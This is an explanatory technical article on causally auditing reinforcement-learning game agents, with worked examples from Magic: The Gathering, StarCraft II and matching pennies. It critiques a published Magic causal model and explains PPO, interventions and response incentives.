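# Auditing the policies of game-playing agents against a causal model of their strategic variables

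## What the audit asks and the ideas it uses

A causal audit of a game-playing agent checks the reasons behind the agent's moves. The auditor first writes down how the important quantities in the game affect one another and the chance of winning. These quantities are called strategic variables, or factors. Each is a named number that summarises part of a position, such as a player's life total minus the opponent's, or the strength of the player's creatures on the table. The auditor then uses these effects to work out how a good player should react when a factor changes, and compares the agent's choices with that reaction.

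Such audits are mostly useful for agents that learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and adjusts itself according to the rewards it collects. Nobody tells the program why a move is good, so its designers can see that it wins but have to find out separately what it is reacting to. *Causal Reinforcement Learning for Complex Card Games* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent test bed for these audits, a benchmark built on the card game Magic: The Gathering that includes a hand-written causal model of the game.

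### What a win rate leaves out

In an invented card game, both players start with 20 life, and a player whose life reaches zero loses. Each turn, a player either attacks with its creatures or keeps them back to block. Player A considers the creatures on both sides and its own life total when deciding. Player B considers only the creatures, so its own life total doesn't affect its moves.

Against the usual opponents, most damage comes from creatures, so a player with little life left nearly always faces the stronger board. In those positions, A and B both hold their creatures back, and an observer sees the same move. They act differently when an opponent has used spells to reduce them to 3 life without affecting their creatures. A keeps its blockers back, while B attacks, has nothing left to block with, and dies on the next turn.

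Suppose that this happens in one game in fifty, and that in half of those games B throws away a win that A would have kept. If A wins 60% of its games, B wins 59%. With 1,000 games for each player, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so a tester will report that the players are equal. Each player would need some 19,000 games before a one-point gap equaled two standard errors. Even that many games may not reveal the fault, because if B chooses its opening hands slightly better than A, it can recover the lost point and make the two win rates equal. A win rate combines the effects of every decision, so a fault in one part of a player's strategy can be canceled out by a strength in another.

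B relies on a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right action in training but isn't what makes it right. It uses the board as a proxy for the danger it is in. Similarly, the opponent's paddle in the video game Pong tends to follow the ball, so a player could do well by tracking that paddle instead of the ball, as long as the pattern holds.

Recording an agent's moves as well as its results does not always show how its policy works. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) describes policies that learn from the same data and choose the same action in every state they can reach, yet differ in which inputs matter most inside them. One might give most weight to fuel and another to position on the map. No record of play could tell such policies apart, but the difference may matter when conditions change and the agents meet states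 they never reached before. To establish that two policies behave identically, Gross and colleagues construct the complete set of reachable states and transitions. This is hardly practical for a card game with shuffled decks and hidden hands, so an auditor of such a game has to choose which situations to create.

### Policy, critic, advantage and PPO

An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, usually written π(a | s) for action a in state s. In the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network. In a given position, it might assign a probability of 0.30 to attacking and 0.70 to holding back.

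The critic is the part of a learning agent that estimates the value V(s), the expected sum of future rewards from state s if the agent keeps playing by its current policy. Later rewards usually count for a little less in this sum. When the only reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and later rewards count in full, the value is the probability of winning. The critic guides training but does not choose actions, so deleting it after training would not change how the agent plays.

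The advantage is how much better an action turned out than the critic expected from that situation. In symbols,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where Q(s, a) is the expected future reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Training programs have to estimate it from play. One way is to add the rewards over the next few steps to the critic's value for the state at the end of them, and then subtract its value for the state at the beginning. If the critic put a position at 0.55, the agent attacked, and a few moves later the critic puts the new position at 0.70 with no reward in between, the attack gets an advantage of about +0.15.

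Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the training method that recurs in later sections. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed it as a simple way to keep learning stable. The agent plays for a while and the program estimates an advantage for each action taken. It then adjusts the policy so that actions with positive advantage become more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely. What distinguishes PPO is a limit on the incentive to change. With r for the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the average of

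$$\min\big(r\,A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" cuts r off at the two bounds and ε is a small number such as 0.2. An attack that had probability 0.30 and a positive advantage thus earns nothing further for rising above 0.36 in that round of updates. With a negative advantage, there is nothing to gain from pushing it below 0.24.

### Causal models and interventions

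A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables with one equation each, saying how each is produced from its causes. Take a position halfway through the invented game and keep three variables with two values each: Board (strong or weak), Life (high or low) and Win (yes or no). A strong board protects the player's life total, and both board and life affect the chance of winning. The model is then

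$$\text{Board} = f_B(U_B),\qquad \text{Life} = f_L(\text{Board}, U_L),\qquad \text{Win} = f_W(\text{Board}, \text{Life}, U_W).$$

The U terms stand for everything the model leaves to chance, such as the order of the cards.

Suppose the board is strong half the time. Life is high in 80% of positions with a strong board and in 20% of positions with a weak one. With a strong board, the player wins 80% of games at high life and 70% at low life. With a weak board, the player wins 40% at high life and 30% at low life. High life therefore raises the win rate by ten percentage points whether the board is strong or weak.

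Sorting finished games by life total gives a very different figure. The player won 72% of games with high life and 38% of games with low life, a gap of 34 points. Most of the gap comes from differences in the board, which was strong in four in five of the high-life positions but only one in five of the low-life positions.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside, regardless of what would normally cause it. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, spell out the operation for a three-variable model of the same shape: the analyst strikes out the equation for the chosen variable, puts a constant in its place and leaves the other equations alone. Under do(Life = high) the board is therefore still strong in half of all positions, and the player wins 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60% of games. Under do(Life = low)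 it wins 50%. The difference is the ten points that life is worth. In general,

$$P(\text{Win}\mid \text{Life}) = \sum_b P(\text{Win}\mid \text{Life}, b)\,P(b\mid \text{Life}),$$

$$P(\text{Win}\mid do(\text{Life})) = \sum_b P(\text{Win}\mid \text{Life}, b)\,P(b),$$

where b runs over the two kinds of board. Only the weights differ. The observed figure weights each board by how often it accompanies that life total, and the interventional figure weights it by how often it occurs at all.

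A correlation can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doctors who prescribe aggressive treatment mainly to patients whose condition they sense to be severe. Those patients do worse on average, so the treatment looks harmful in the records when it may well be helping.

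Intervening on a variable changes its effects but not its causes. Setting Life therefore leaves Board unchanged, while switching Board from weak to strong also raises Life. That switch increases the win rate from 32% to 78%. Of those 46 percentage points, 40 come directly from Board and six come through Life.

The same arithmetic can be used to audit a player's decisions. In this example, B attacks with probability 0.9 when its board is strong and 0.1 when its board is weak, regardless of its life total. A attacks with probability 0.9 when its board and life total are both good, 0.1 when both are bad, and 0.5 when one is good and the other is bad.

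| Probability of attacking | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed when life is high | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Observed when life is low | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| After do(Life = high) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| After do(Life = low) | 0.30 | 0.50 |

B's life total has no influence on its actions, but B looks cautious in the observed rows because it attacks nearly three times as often at high life as at low life. A policy's response to a variable is the change in its action probabilities when an intervention sets that variable to a different value. Here, A's response to the drop in life is −0.40 and B's is zero.

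In this toy case, a careful analyst could have found the right answer from the records alone by applying the second formula, because the records include all four combinations of board and life. This method fails if a strong board and a low life total never occur together in the recorded games, or if nobody recorded the variable behind the correlation. With a game simulator, the auditor can create the missing positions.

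### Game model, critic and policy

The causal model, the critic's estimates and the policy's choices are different things that are easy to confuse. The causal model is a person's account of the game. It contains claims such as "low life reduces the chance of winning", which are true or false regardless of which agent is playing. The critic's estimates are predictions about how one agent's games will go. The policy's choices are what the agent does, and neither the causal model nor the critic's estimates describe them.

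Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, draw a closely related distinction between an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and predictions of those outcomes, and they complain that earlier work in their area often left unclear which of these it was explaining. They illustrate it with a driverless car that follows road signs showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction both turnings lead to the destination by routes of equal length. The arrow on the sign determines which way the car turns, but has no effect on how far it travels. The printed distance has no influence on the steering, and yet it is just what an observer would want in order to predict the rest of the trip. (Their "outcomes" are those of one particular agent, so they correspond only loosely to a causal model, which makes a general claim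 about the game and may be mistaken.)

In reinforcement learning, the gap between critic and policy arises because training adjusts the policy by advantages rather than values. Suppose that at 18 life attacking wins 75% of the time and holding back wins 65%, and that at 5 life the figures are 45% and 35%. For a player that attacks half the time, an accurate critic gives 0.70 in the first position and 0.40 in the second, so it is highly sensitive to life. But the advantage of attacking is +0.05 in both, so training has no basis for making the policy treat the two positions differently, and a good player would not. At 3 life, with the opponent ready to strike back, attacking might win 10% of the time and holding back 30%. Holding back is now better, so a good player must change its move. An accurate critic does not guarantee that a trained policy will do so, because the policy may have met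 too few such positions to learn from them.

An audit of the policy therefore has to end in a statement about the policy. An example would be that, in positions of a stated kind, lowering the agent's life total from 18 to 3 and changing nothing else reduces its probability of attacking by a stated amount. Statements about the game ("life total matters in this game") or the critic ("the critic gives a lower value at low life") do not qualify. The auditor then compares the change in attack probability with the expected response, which is what good play requires according to the causal model. The auditor has to fix the expected response before testing, because it is easy to justify whatever the agent did afterwards.

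Auditors have three kinds of evidence to draw on, and these differ in how near they come to a statement of that form.

Changing the game comes closest. The auditor edits part of a position in the simulator, keeps the rest unchanged as far as the rules allow, and records the new action probabilities. This measures the policy itself, but only for the positions and changes the auditor thought to try.

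Another source is a factor-aligned critic, which has a separate output for each strategic variable in the causal model. An ordinary critic gives a single advantage for an attack, while this one gives an advantage for life, another for board strength, and so on. The auditor can check whether each advantage rises and falls with the change the causal model predicts in that factor. The correlation between the advantage and the predicted change is the factor output's calibration. Calibration describes the critic, so conclusions about the policy need a separate argument.

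Finally, the auditor can search the network for a pattern of internal activity that tracks the life total. Finding one would establish that the information is present in the network, but not that the policy uses it. To test that, the auditor has to alter the pattern and see whether the action probabilities change.

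## Writing down the causal model of the game

To measure how a policy responds to life totals or board strength, an auditor needs a causal model that specifies the effects of those variables. The invented game's probabilities were given, but for a real game somebody has to choose the variables and write the equations. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues did this by hand for their Magic benchmark, working from the strategic theory of the game. They preferred this to learning a model from data because people can read a handwritten model and its author decides the direction of each arrow.

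### The Magic model

In Magic, each player starts with 20 life, a deck of 60 cards and a hand of seven. Some cards are lands, which produce mana that the player uses to cast spells. A player may put at most one land on the table per turn, and it can produce mana from then on. A creature spell puts a creature on the table, and a creature's power is the damage it deals. Lands, creatures and other cards that stay on the table are called permanents. A removal spell gets rid of an opposing creature.

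The model has 13 variables in four layers.

| Layer | Variable | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Mana (this turn) | Mana-producing permanents the player controls |
| | LandDrop | 1 if the player has at least one land in hand, otherwise 0 |
| | ManaCreatures | Creatures on the table that produce mana |
| | Mana (next turn) | Mana this turn + LandDrop + ManaCreatures |
| | CardCount | Cards in hand |
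| | HasRemoval | 1 if the player has a removal spell in hand, otherwise 0 |
| Board | BoardPress | Total power of own creatures minus that of the opponent's |
| | ThreatDensity | Share of own permanents that are threats |
| Position | CardAdv | Own permanents minus opponent's permanents |
| | Tempo | Share of own mana spent minus share of opponent's mana spent |
| | LifeBuffer | Own life minus opponent's life |
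| | RemovalAvail | Copy of HasRemoval |
| Outcome | WinProb | Probability of winning |

Six of these feed directly into win probability, through a logistic function:

$$\text{WinProb} = \sigma\big(w_1\,\text{CardAdv} + w_2\,\text{BoardPress} + w_3\,\text{Tempo} + w_4\,\text{LifeBuffer} + w_5\,\text{ThreatDensity} + w_6\,\text{RemovalAvail}\big),$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a total of zero gives 50%.

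Suppose a player has four lands, one creature of power 3 and 15 life, with a removal spell and a land in hand. The opponent has five lands, two creatures of power 2 each and 12 life. The player spent three of its four mana this turn, and the opponent spent all five. Card advantage is −2, board pressure −1, tempo −0.25, life buffer +3, threat density 0.2 (if the creature is the only threat) and removal availability 1. With made-up weights of 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, in the order of the formula, the total is 0.1 and the win probability is 52.5%.

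Most equations in the Magic model define a variable rather than describe a cause. Board pressure, for example, is a sum of creature powers, so creature power does not cause it in the way that a weak board can cause a loss. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal estimates in the social sciences, calls such an equation definitional and notes that no experiment can break it. Only the equations for next-turn mana and win probability describe causal relationships. None of the printed equations lets one of the six factors affect another, so a strong board does not protect the player's life total in this model, although it did in the invented game.

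### Playing a land

An auditor should test a causal model of the game before using it to judge a player. One claim to test comes from da Costa Cunha and colleagues, who write that playing a land performs the intervention do(LandDrop = 1), which propagates through next-turn mana and the board variables to win probability. Any Magic player would agree with the substance of this claim, since more mana lets a player cast stronger creatures.

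In the printed equations, setting LandDrop to 1 can raise next-turn mana, but next-turn mana does not appear on the right-hand side of any other equation, so the predicted change in win probability is exactly zero.

The definition of LandDrop makes the problem worse. The variable records whether the player holds a land, which they must do to play one. LandDrop is therefore already 1 when the player chooses whether to play a land, so setting it to 1 changes nothing, not even next-turn mana. Playing the last land in hand changes LandDrop from 1 to 0.

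We can also carry out the move in the example position and recompute the factors. The player now has six permanents, so card advantage rises from −2 to −1. Threat density falls from 1/5 to 1/6, and tempo falls from −0.25 to −0.40 because the player has spent three of five mana instead of three of four. The formula gives 55.6%, up from 52.5%. The whole gain comes from counting the land as one more permanent. Mana enters the formula only as the divisor in tempo, where an unused extra land counts against the player.

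Taken literally, the definitions also count mana-producing creatures twice. A player with four lands and one such creature, Llanowar Elves, who plays a fifth land will have six sources of mana next turn, but the equation gives seven. Drawing cards has the same problem as playing lands, because the number of cards in hand has no printed effect on any other variable.

The released code may contain an equation from mana to the board, in which case the printed model is merely incomplete. Such an equation is hard to write because the effect of mana depends on the player's hand and on what the player does next. A fifth land is valuable to a player who holds a five-mana creature and will cast it, but nearly worthless to a player with an empty hand. Anyone who writes the equation therefore has to assume some way of playing.

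### Where the weights come from

Strategic theory supplies the factors in the win-probability formula but not their weights. The benchmark fits the weights by logistic regression on the results of finished games, storing 2,000 games and refitting after every 200. Each weight therefore describes how a factor was associated with winning in those games, among positions with similar values of the other five factors. It equals a causal effect only if nothing outside the six factors influences both the factor and the result.

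Hand size is a likely example of such an outside influence. A player with many cards is more likely to have a removal spell, and is also more likely to win because of the other cards. Suppose that removal spells are useless, that full and thin hands are equally common, and that players win 60% of games from a full hand and 40% from a thin one. A patient policy saves its removal, so it has some in 80% of full hands and 20% of thin ones. It wins 56% of games when holding removal and 44% when not, which gives removal a weight of 0.48 in a regression on that factor alone (with a constant term). A hasty policy casts removal as soon as it can, so it has some in 30% of full hands and 20% of thin ones. Its win rates are 52% and 49%, and the weight drops to 0.11, even though the rules of the game and the value of a removal spell are the same for both policies.

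Even without this distortion, the weights could shift as the agent learns. A removal spell helps a player who aims it at the right creature much more than a beginner who wastes it, so its true effect on winning changes with the policy. The benchmark also rescales each factor by its spread in the stored games before fitting, so a weight grows when the agent starts to reach more varied positions. The weights also depend on when the six values are recorded. If they come from the end of each game, when the loser is usually at zero life, life buffer will get most of the weight regardless of what decided the game ten turns earlier.

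The formula as printed has no constant term, so after the rescaling, a position that is average on all six factors gets a win probability of 50%. This is odd for the Domain Ramp deck, because the benchmark's PPO agent won about a fifth of its games with it.

None of this prevents the weights from being good predictors. The difficulty is in using them as a standard of play, because the agent's own games helped to set them. If the agent never learned to use its removal spells, the regression would find that removal hardly matters, and an auditor relying on the weights would see nothing wrong with an agent that ignores it. (The critic described in a later section also starts from these weights.)

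### The same board pressure from different creatures

The intervention do(BoardPress = 5) does not determine a single win probability, because different sets of creatures can produce the same board pressure. Suppose both players have four lands, equal life and equal tempo, and the opponent has no creatures. One creature of power 5 and five creatures of power 1 then give the same board pressure, but card advantage is +1 and threat density 1/5 with the large creature, compared with +5 and 5/9 with the small ones. Using the made-up weights from before and no removal in hand, the formula gives a win probability of 69% for the large creature and 86% for the small ones.

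The choice would matter in play as well as in the formula. If the opponent later produces one blocker, it can stop the large creature's whole attack but only one of the five small creatures. A single removal spell takes away all of the pressure if it hits the large creature, but only a fifth if it hits a small one.

Spirtes and Scheines described this problem in 2004, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. They call a manipulation ambiguous when setting a variable does not determine the values of the underlying variables that produce the effect. Their hypothetical example is total cholesterol, which combines LDL, a cause of heart disease, with HDL, which prevents it. Total cholesterol is medium both when LDL is high and HDL is low, which gives a 0.8 probability of heart disease, and when LDL is low and HDL is high, which gives a probability of 0.1. A randomised trial of one drug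 would yield a single figure for the effect of medium cholesterol, but would not show that another drug could reach the same total with the opposite result.

Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to answer what setting total cholesterol to medium does. One can report all the possible effects, assign probabilities to the different ways of reaching that total, or reply "can't tell". Giving one of the possible effects without a warning is misleading.

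They also show that a manipulation can be ambiguous for one outcome and not for another. If both routes to medium total cholesterol led to the same risk of heart disease, the effect on heart disease would be determinate, but the effect on a disease that depends on HDL alone would still be ambiguous. Similarly, with board pressure, an attack against an opponent without creatures deals five damage whichever creatures make it up, so the effect on the opponent's life this turn is determinate, but the effect on card advantage is ambiguous.

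Tsao and colleagues turn this into a general rule: any causal claim about an aggregate presupposes a distribution over its components, even if nobody states it. In the linear case,

$$\text{effect of raising the aggregate by one} = \sum_j \beta_j d_j,$$

where β_j is the effect of component j on the outcome and d_j is the average amount by which component j moves when the aggregate goes up by one. Take the life buffer. Suppose that in some position a point of the player's own life adds one percentage point to its chance of winning, and a point of the opponent's life subtracts three. Raising the buffer by one is then worth one percentage point if the player gains life, three if the opponent loses it, and two if each total moves by half a point.

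The effect of changing an aggregate doesn't depend on how its components are changed if every component matters equally. According to *Lost in Aggregation*, this condition comes close to making the aggregate trivial. A theorem in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) uses a corresponding condition to establish when a model over averages can exactly replace a detailed one. The Magic formula makes the same assumption about life, since it counts both 20 against 17 and 4 against 1 as +3, although few players would treat those positions alike.

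Researchers disagree about how far the problem can be solved. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) expresses doubt that the aggregates in everyday causal talk generally satisfy any consistency condition, however weak, because so much depends on how one intervenes. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) takes a more practical approach, requiring the modeller to state how each high-level intervention works at the low level. The practical approach suits a card game because an auditor can list and set every permanent on the table, which a doctor cannot do with the components of a patient's blood. For instance, the auditor can raise board pressure without changing the other five factors by exchanging a creature of power 2 for one of power 5, provided that both count as threats.

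### Models of StarCraft II, drawn by hand and learned from play

Earlier work on the real-time strategy game StarCraft II used causal models to explain agents' moves. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, drew a graph over nine state variables for a reduced version of the game with four actions. They called it an action influence model, because every arrow belongs to an action. The number of supply depots, for example, depends on the number of workers only when the agent builds a depot. People supply the arrows, and regression on the agent's recorded play supplies the equations. (The Magic model could have used this device. "Play a land" would then have had its own equation for the number of lands, and nobody would have needed LandDrop to stand for both holding a land and playing one.)

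If a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks, the program follows the arrows from depots to army size to destroyed enemy units and buildings. It then outputs the explanation that more depots serve the goal of destroying more of the enemy.

Madumal and colleagues first tested the model by using it to predict the agent's next action. The program computes each variable's next value under each equation and predicts the action attached to the value that differs most from the present one. These predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II with linear equations, but only about 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous actions the method could not handle. They then showed gameplay clips to 120 people, with different kinds of explanation or none, and asked them to predict the agent's next action in eight further clips. People who had seen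 the causal explanations averaged 10.90 points out of 16, and those who had seen none averaged 8.53. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8. The explanations had no statistically significant effect on trust.

Neither evaluation tested why the policy chooses its moves. The prediction program predicts that the agent will do whatever changes the game most, and it scores well if the agent's moves usually fit that rule, whatever the agent is reacting to. Player B, which ignored its life total, would often pass such a test.

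The same four researchers acknowledged the gap in a follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They wrote that because their equations describe the environment, the explanations tell a user why an action would be a good idea rather than why the agent chose it. To address this, they trained a decision tree to imitate the agent and took the reasons from the tree. The explanations then reflect the policy, but only through its recorded choices, and Gross and colleagues showed that policies that make the same choices can differ internally.

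The method also discards any variable in the tree that is not on the causal chain from the action to the reward, treating it as causally irrelevant. In one example, the tree gives the size of the army and the number of barracks as reasons for building a depot, but the explanation keeps only the size of the army. This step is reasonable for someone who wants a short and sensible explanation, but unhelpful for an auditor, who would want to see the discarded variables first because one of them may be a shortcut.

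If a program learns the graph as well as the equations, nobody has to draw it by hand. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) used a program that checks each pair of variables and draws an arrow from one to the other if the first's present value helps to predict the second's next value once all the remaining variables are known. They tested it on a StarCraft II exercise in which the agent has 15 minutes to train as many marines as possible, using six variables such as the numbers of workers and barracks and the amount of money. The program found several of the game's rules, including that barracks require a supply depot and that marines come from barracks. But it found no arrow from workers to money, although human players know that workers bring in the income. Yu and colleagues say this happened because the agent had not experimented enough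 with building more workers.

Yu and colleagues evaluated the model and its usefulness for training. In an artificial environment with known dependencies and deliberately misleading correlations, the method recovered 99.3% of the dependencies. Agents trained on the model's simulated games did about as well as agents trained on less readable models. Yu and colleagues also drew one conclusion about a policy, in a task where a spacecraft has to land. Because the method found no causes for the variable recording whether the craft had come to rest, they concluded that coming to rest was not important to the agent's policy. That doesn't follow, because the craft may have come to rest too seldom for the method to learn the causes, and a policy can react to a variable even if the model contains no causes for it.

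Hand-written and learned causal models tend to contain different errors. The Magic model's error over LandDrop was made by the people who wrote it and doesn't depend on any agent's play, so a reader who knows the game can find it by hand. The learned graph lacks an arrow from workers to money because of the agent's own habits. An auditor using that graph would have no grounds for expecting the agent to build workers for income, and so would excuse the fault that caused the missing arrow. This is a strong reason for auditors to have a person draw the arrows, or at least to learn them from other players' games.

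### Checking the model against the simulator

da Costa Cunha and colleagues compute the effects of interventions by re-evaluating the equations, without running the game. Their experiments compare agents and examine a critic, and do not test the model's predictions against play. An auditor can do this with a simulator that allows one to save a position, edit it and play on from there.

1. Trace every claimed effect through the equations on paper. A claim such as "playing a land raises the chance of winning" needs an unbroken path from the changed variable to the outcome, with the right sign. LandDrop fails here, before any computing.

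2. Write down how to set each variable. For an aggregate, list at least two ways that differ in their components, such as one large creature and several small ones.

3. Collect positions from the games of several players, including scripted ones and weak ones. Positions from a single agent would test the model only where that agent tends to go.

4. Edit each position, recompute all the variables and compare them with the values that the model predicts. This requires no further play and catches errors of bookkeeping. For a land moved from the hand to the table, do(LandDrop = 1) predicts no change in any of the six factors, whereas card advantage in fact rises by one.

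5. Play the original and the edited position to the end many times, with the same players and fresh shuffles of the unseen cards, and compare the difference in win rates with the prediction. Near a win rate of 50%, 800 games from each version make a difference of five percentage points equal to two standard errors. Training on the benchmark runs at about 500,000 steps in two hours on one graphics card. At that speed, 1,600 games with 100 decisions left in each would take some 40 minutes, and the auditor can spread them over many positions to estimate an average effect.

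6. Repeat the comparison with other players in control and with the other ways of setting the variable. If an effect keeps its sign throughout, the auditor can rely on its direction. If the sign changes with the player, the model has to say which kind of player it describes. If it changes with the way of setting an aggregate, the components should replace the aggregate in the model.

7. Correct the model, test it again on positions that played no part in the correction, and then leave it alone during the audit.

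## Working out how the policy ought to respond

Once the causal model has passed its own tests, the auditor has to turn the variables' effects on winning into predictions about moves. This is easy to get wrong because a variable can affect the result without affecting the best move, as the comparison of 18 and 5 life showed.

Suppose the opponent is at 3 life and the agent holds Lightning Strike, a spell that deals 3 damage, and has the mana to cast it. Casting it at the opponent wins the game immediately, so it is the best move whether the agent is at 18 life or 3. The auditor should therefore expect no response to the agent's own life total, even though that total changes the win probability in the Magic formula. Counting only the life buffer, with the made-up weight of 0.1, the formula gives 82% at 18 life and 50% at 3. The drop is partly right, since an agent that passes the turn is in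 far more danger at 3 life.

Small changes to the position would invalidate this prediction. Two of the five decks in da Costa Cunha and colleagues' benchmark contain counterspells, which cancel a spell as a player casts it. If the opponent has mana for a counterspell, an agent at 18 life can wait for a safer moment, while an agent at 3 life may have to take the risk now. The auditor therefore has to specify that the opponent has no mana available.

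The agent may also have a second way to win, such as attacking with a creature that the opponent cannot block. A policy that casts the spell at high life and attacks at low life responds to its life total but is no less likely to win. Playing a land before casting the spell is harmless too. The sensible prediction is therefore that the agent will win before the turn ends with probability close to 1 at any life total.

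### Response incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general definition of when a good decision-maker has to react to a variable. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs whose variables include a decision and a utility, the quantity that the decision-maker tries to maximise. An arrow from a variable into the decision means that the decision-maker sees that variable when choosing.

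A policy responds to a variable X if some intervention on X would change the decision in some circumstances:

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)\quad\text{for some } x \text{ and } \varepsilon,$$

where ε stands for everything left to chance, D is the decision without the intervention, and D_x is the decision under do(X = x). X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. In the position with two ways to win, one optimal policy always casts the spell, so the agent's life total has no response incentive even though other optimal policies may react to it.

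The graph alone can rule out some incentives. An observation X is useless if the other observations and the decision already contain everything that X could reveal about the utility:

$$X \perp \text{Utility} \mid \text{Decision, other observations}.$$

The symbol ⊥ stands for d-separation, a property of the arrows that guarantees this kind of independence. To apply the test, one deletes the arrows from useless observations to the decision. If no directed path from X to the decision remains, X cannot have a response incentive. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) breaks the test into conditions that are easier to check by hand: X must influence something the agent observes, the decision must influence the utility, and that observation must still be informative about the utility once the decision and the other observations are known.

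Take a small game in which the agent decides whether to attack. It sees its life total, the opponent's creatures, the damage it took last turn and the artwork on its lands. The causal arrows are

$$\text{Creatures} \to \text{Damage} \to \text{Life} \to \text{Win},\qquad \text{Creatures} \to \text{Win},\qquad \text{Attack} \to \text{Win}.$$

| Variable | Informative once the rest is known? | Response incentive possible? |
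|---|---|---|
| Life | Yes | Yes |
| Opponent's creatures | Yes | Yes |
| Damage last turn | No | Yes, through life |
| Land artwork | No | No |

If the auditor raises last turn's damage and lets the life total fall accordingly, a good player may well become more cautious, but the player has no reason to react if the auditor changes only the damage record and leaves life unchanged. The auditor therefore has to specify, for each expected response, which other variables change with the one being set.

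A variable can have a response incentive even if the agent never sees it. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their example, race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences the grade, so good predictions can respond to race through the school. Gender carries no information about grades and has no response incentive. Removing the school from the inputs removes the incentive to respond to race. In Magic, the opponent's hand could be such a variable, since the agent cannot see it but can see the plays it leads to.

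The test shows only that an incentive is possible. Life has an arrow to winning and passes the test, but it has no response incentive when the agent holds the winning spell. Everitt and colleagues also note that the graph cannot show how strong an incentive is. Their theorem covers a single decision, but a turn in the Magic benchmark takes 10 to 20 decisions, so the auditor has to assume how the agent will make the rest. For example, holding back a creature is worth little if the agent will later fail to block with it.

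### What the Magic formula implies

All six factors in the Magic formula feed directly into win probability, so a graph test would allow a response incentive on any that the agent can observe. The formula is much more restrictive because it adds the factors together. Suppose two moves lead to totals of 0.4 and 0.2, or win probabilities of 60% and 55%. If the agent has 12 less life, both totals fall by 1.2 and the probabilities become 31% and 27%, so the first move is still better. No change in life can reverse the ranking as long as each move still changes the factors by the same amounts.

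The benchmark's designers write that the life buffer changes a player's risk tolerance, but the formula can produce this effect only for moves with uncertain results. Suppose a safe move gives a total of 1, while a gamble gives 3 or −1 with equal probability. The safe move wins 73% of the time and the gamble 61%. If all the totals fall by 2, the safe move wins 27% of the time and the gamble 39%. A player who is far behind should therefore gamble, which is reasonable, but this applies equally whether the player is behind by 20 life or by 10 permanents.

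The formula omits the danger of dying next turn, which is the reason for keeping blockers back at 3 life. An auditor could add a variable for whether the opponent's creatures could deal enough damage to kill the agent. Attacking with the last blocker would then change that variable at 3 life but not at 18, and the model would yield the response a Magic player expects.

### Opponents who adapt

So far we have treated the opponent as a fixed part of the environment. If the opponent can adapt, a change that favours one of a player's moves may alter the opponent's behaviour and not the player's.

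Matching pennies is the simplest example. Row and Column each choose heads or tails. Row earns 1 if the choices match, and Column earns 1 if they differ. Now let Row's payoff for heads-heads be X instead of 1. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Neither can play the same side every time here, because the other would exploit it. Both must therefore mix, and a player is willing to mix only if heads and tails pay equally well. Let p be Row's probability of heads and q Column's. Row earns Xq on average from heads and 1 − q from tails, so

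$$Xq = 1-q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{1}{1+X}.$$

Column earns 1 − p from heads and p from tails, so

$$1-p = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1}{2}.$$

With X = 1, both players choose heads half the time. When X rises to 9, Column's probability of heads falls to 0.1, and Row's average earnings rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Row still chooses heads half the time, because Column could exploit any other mixture.

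The change in payoff should not alter how often Row plays heads in equilibrium. If Column kept tossing a fair coin, however, heads would pay Row 4.5 on average and tails 0.5, so Row's probability of playing heads should rise by 0.5. An auditor who ignored the opponent would expect Row to play heads more often in both cases.

People do not follow the equilibrium prediction closely. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) discusses experiments by Ochs (1995) with this game at X = 1, 4 and 9. Sixteen people played each version, keeping the same role for 56 to 64 rounds against randomly chosen partners. Those in Row's position played the high-paying side more often as its payoff rose, which economists call an own-payoff effect.

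One explanation is that people make mistakes, but make costly mistakes less often. A common formula for this is

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{e^{\pi_H/\mu}}{e^{\pi_H/\mu}+e^{\pi_T/\mu}},$$

where π_H and π_T are the average payoffs of heads and tails, and μ is the amount of noise. If both players choose in this way with μ = 1 and X = 9, Row plays heads 89% of the time and Column 31%. Goeree and colleagues found that noise alone predicted a larger own-payoff effect than Ochs had observed. Adding risk aversion, which makes a large payoff count for less, improved the fit, and they estimated similar levels of it from three separate sets of experiments.

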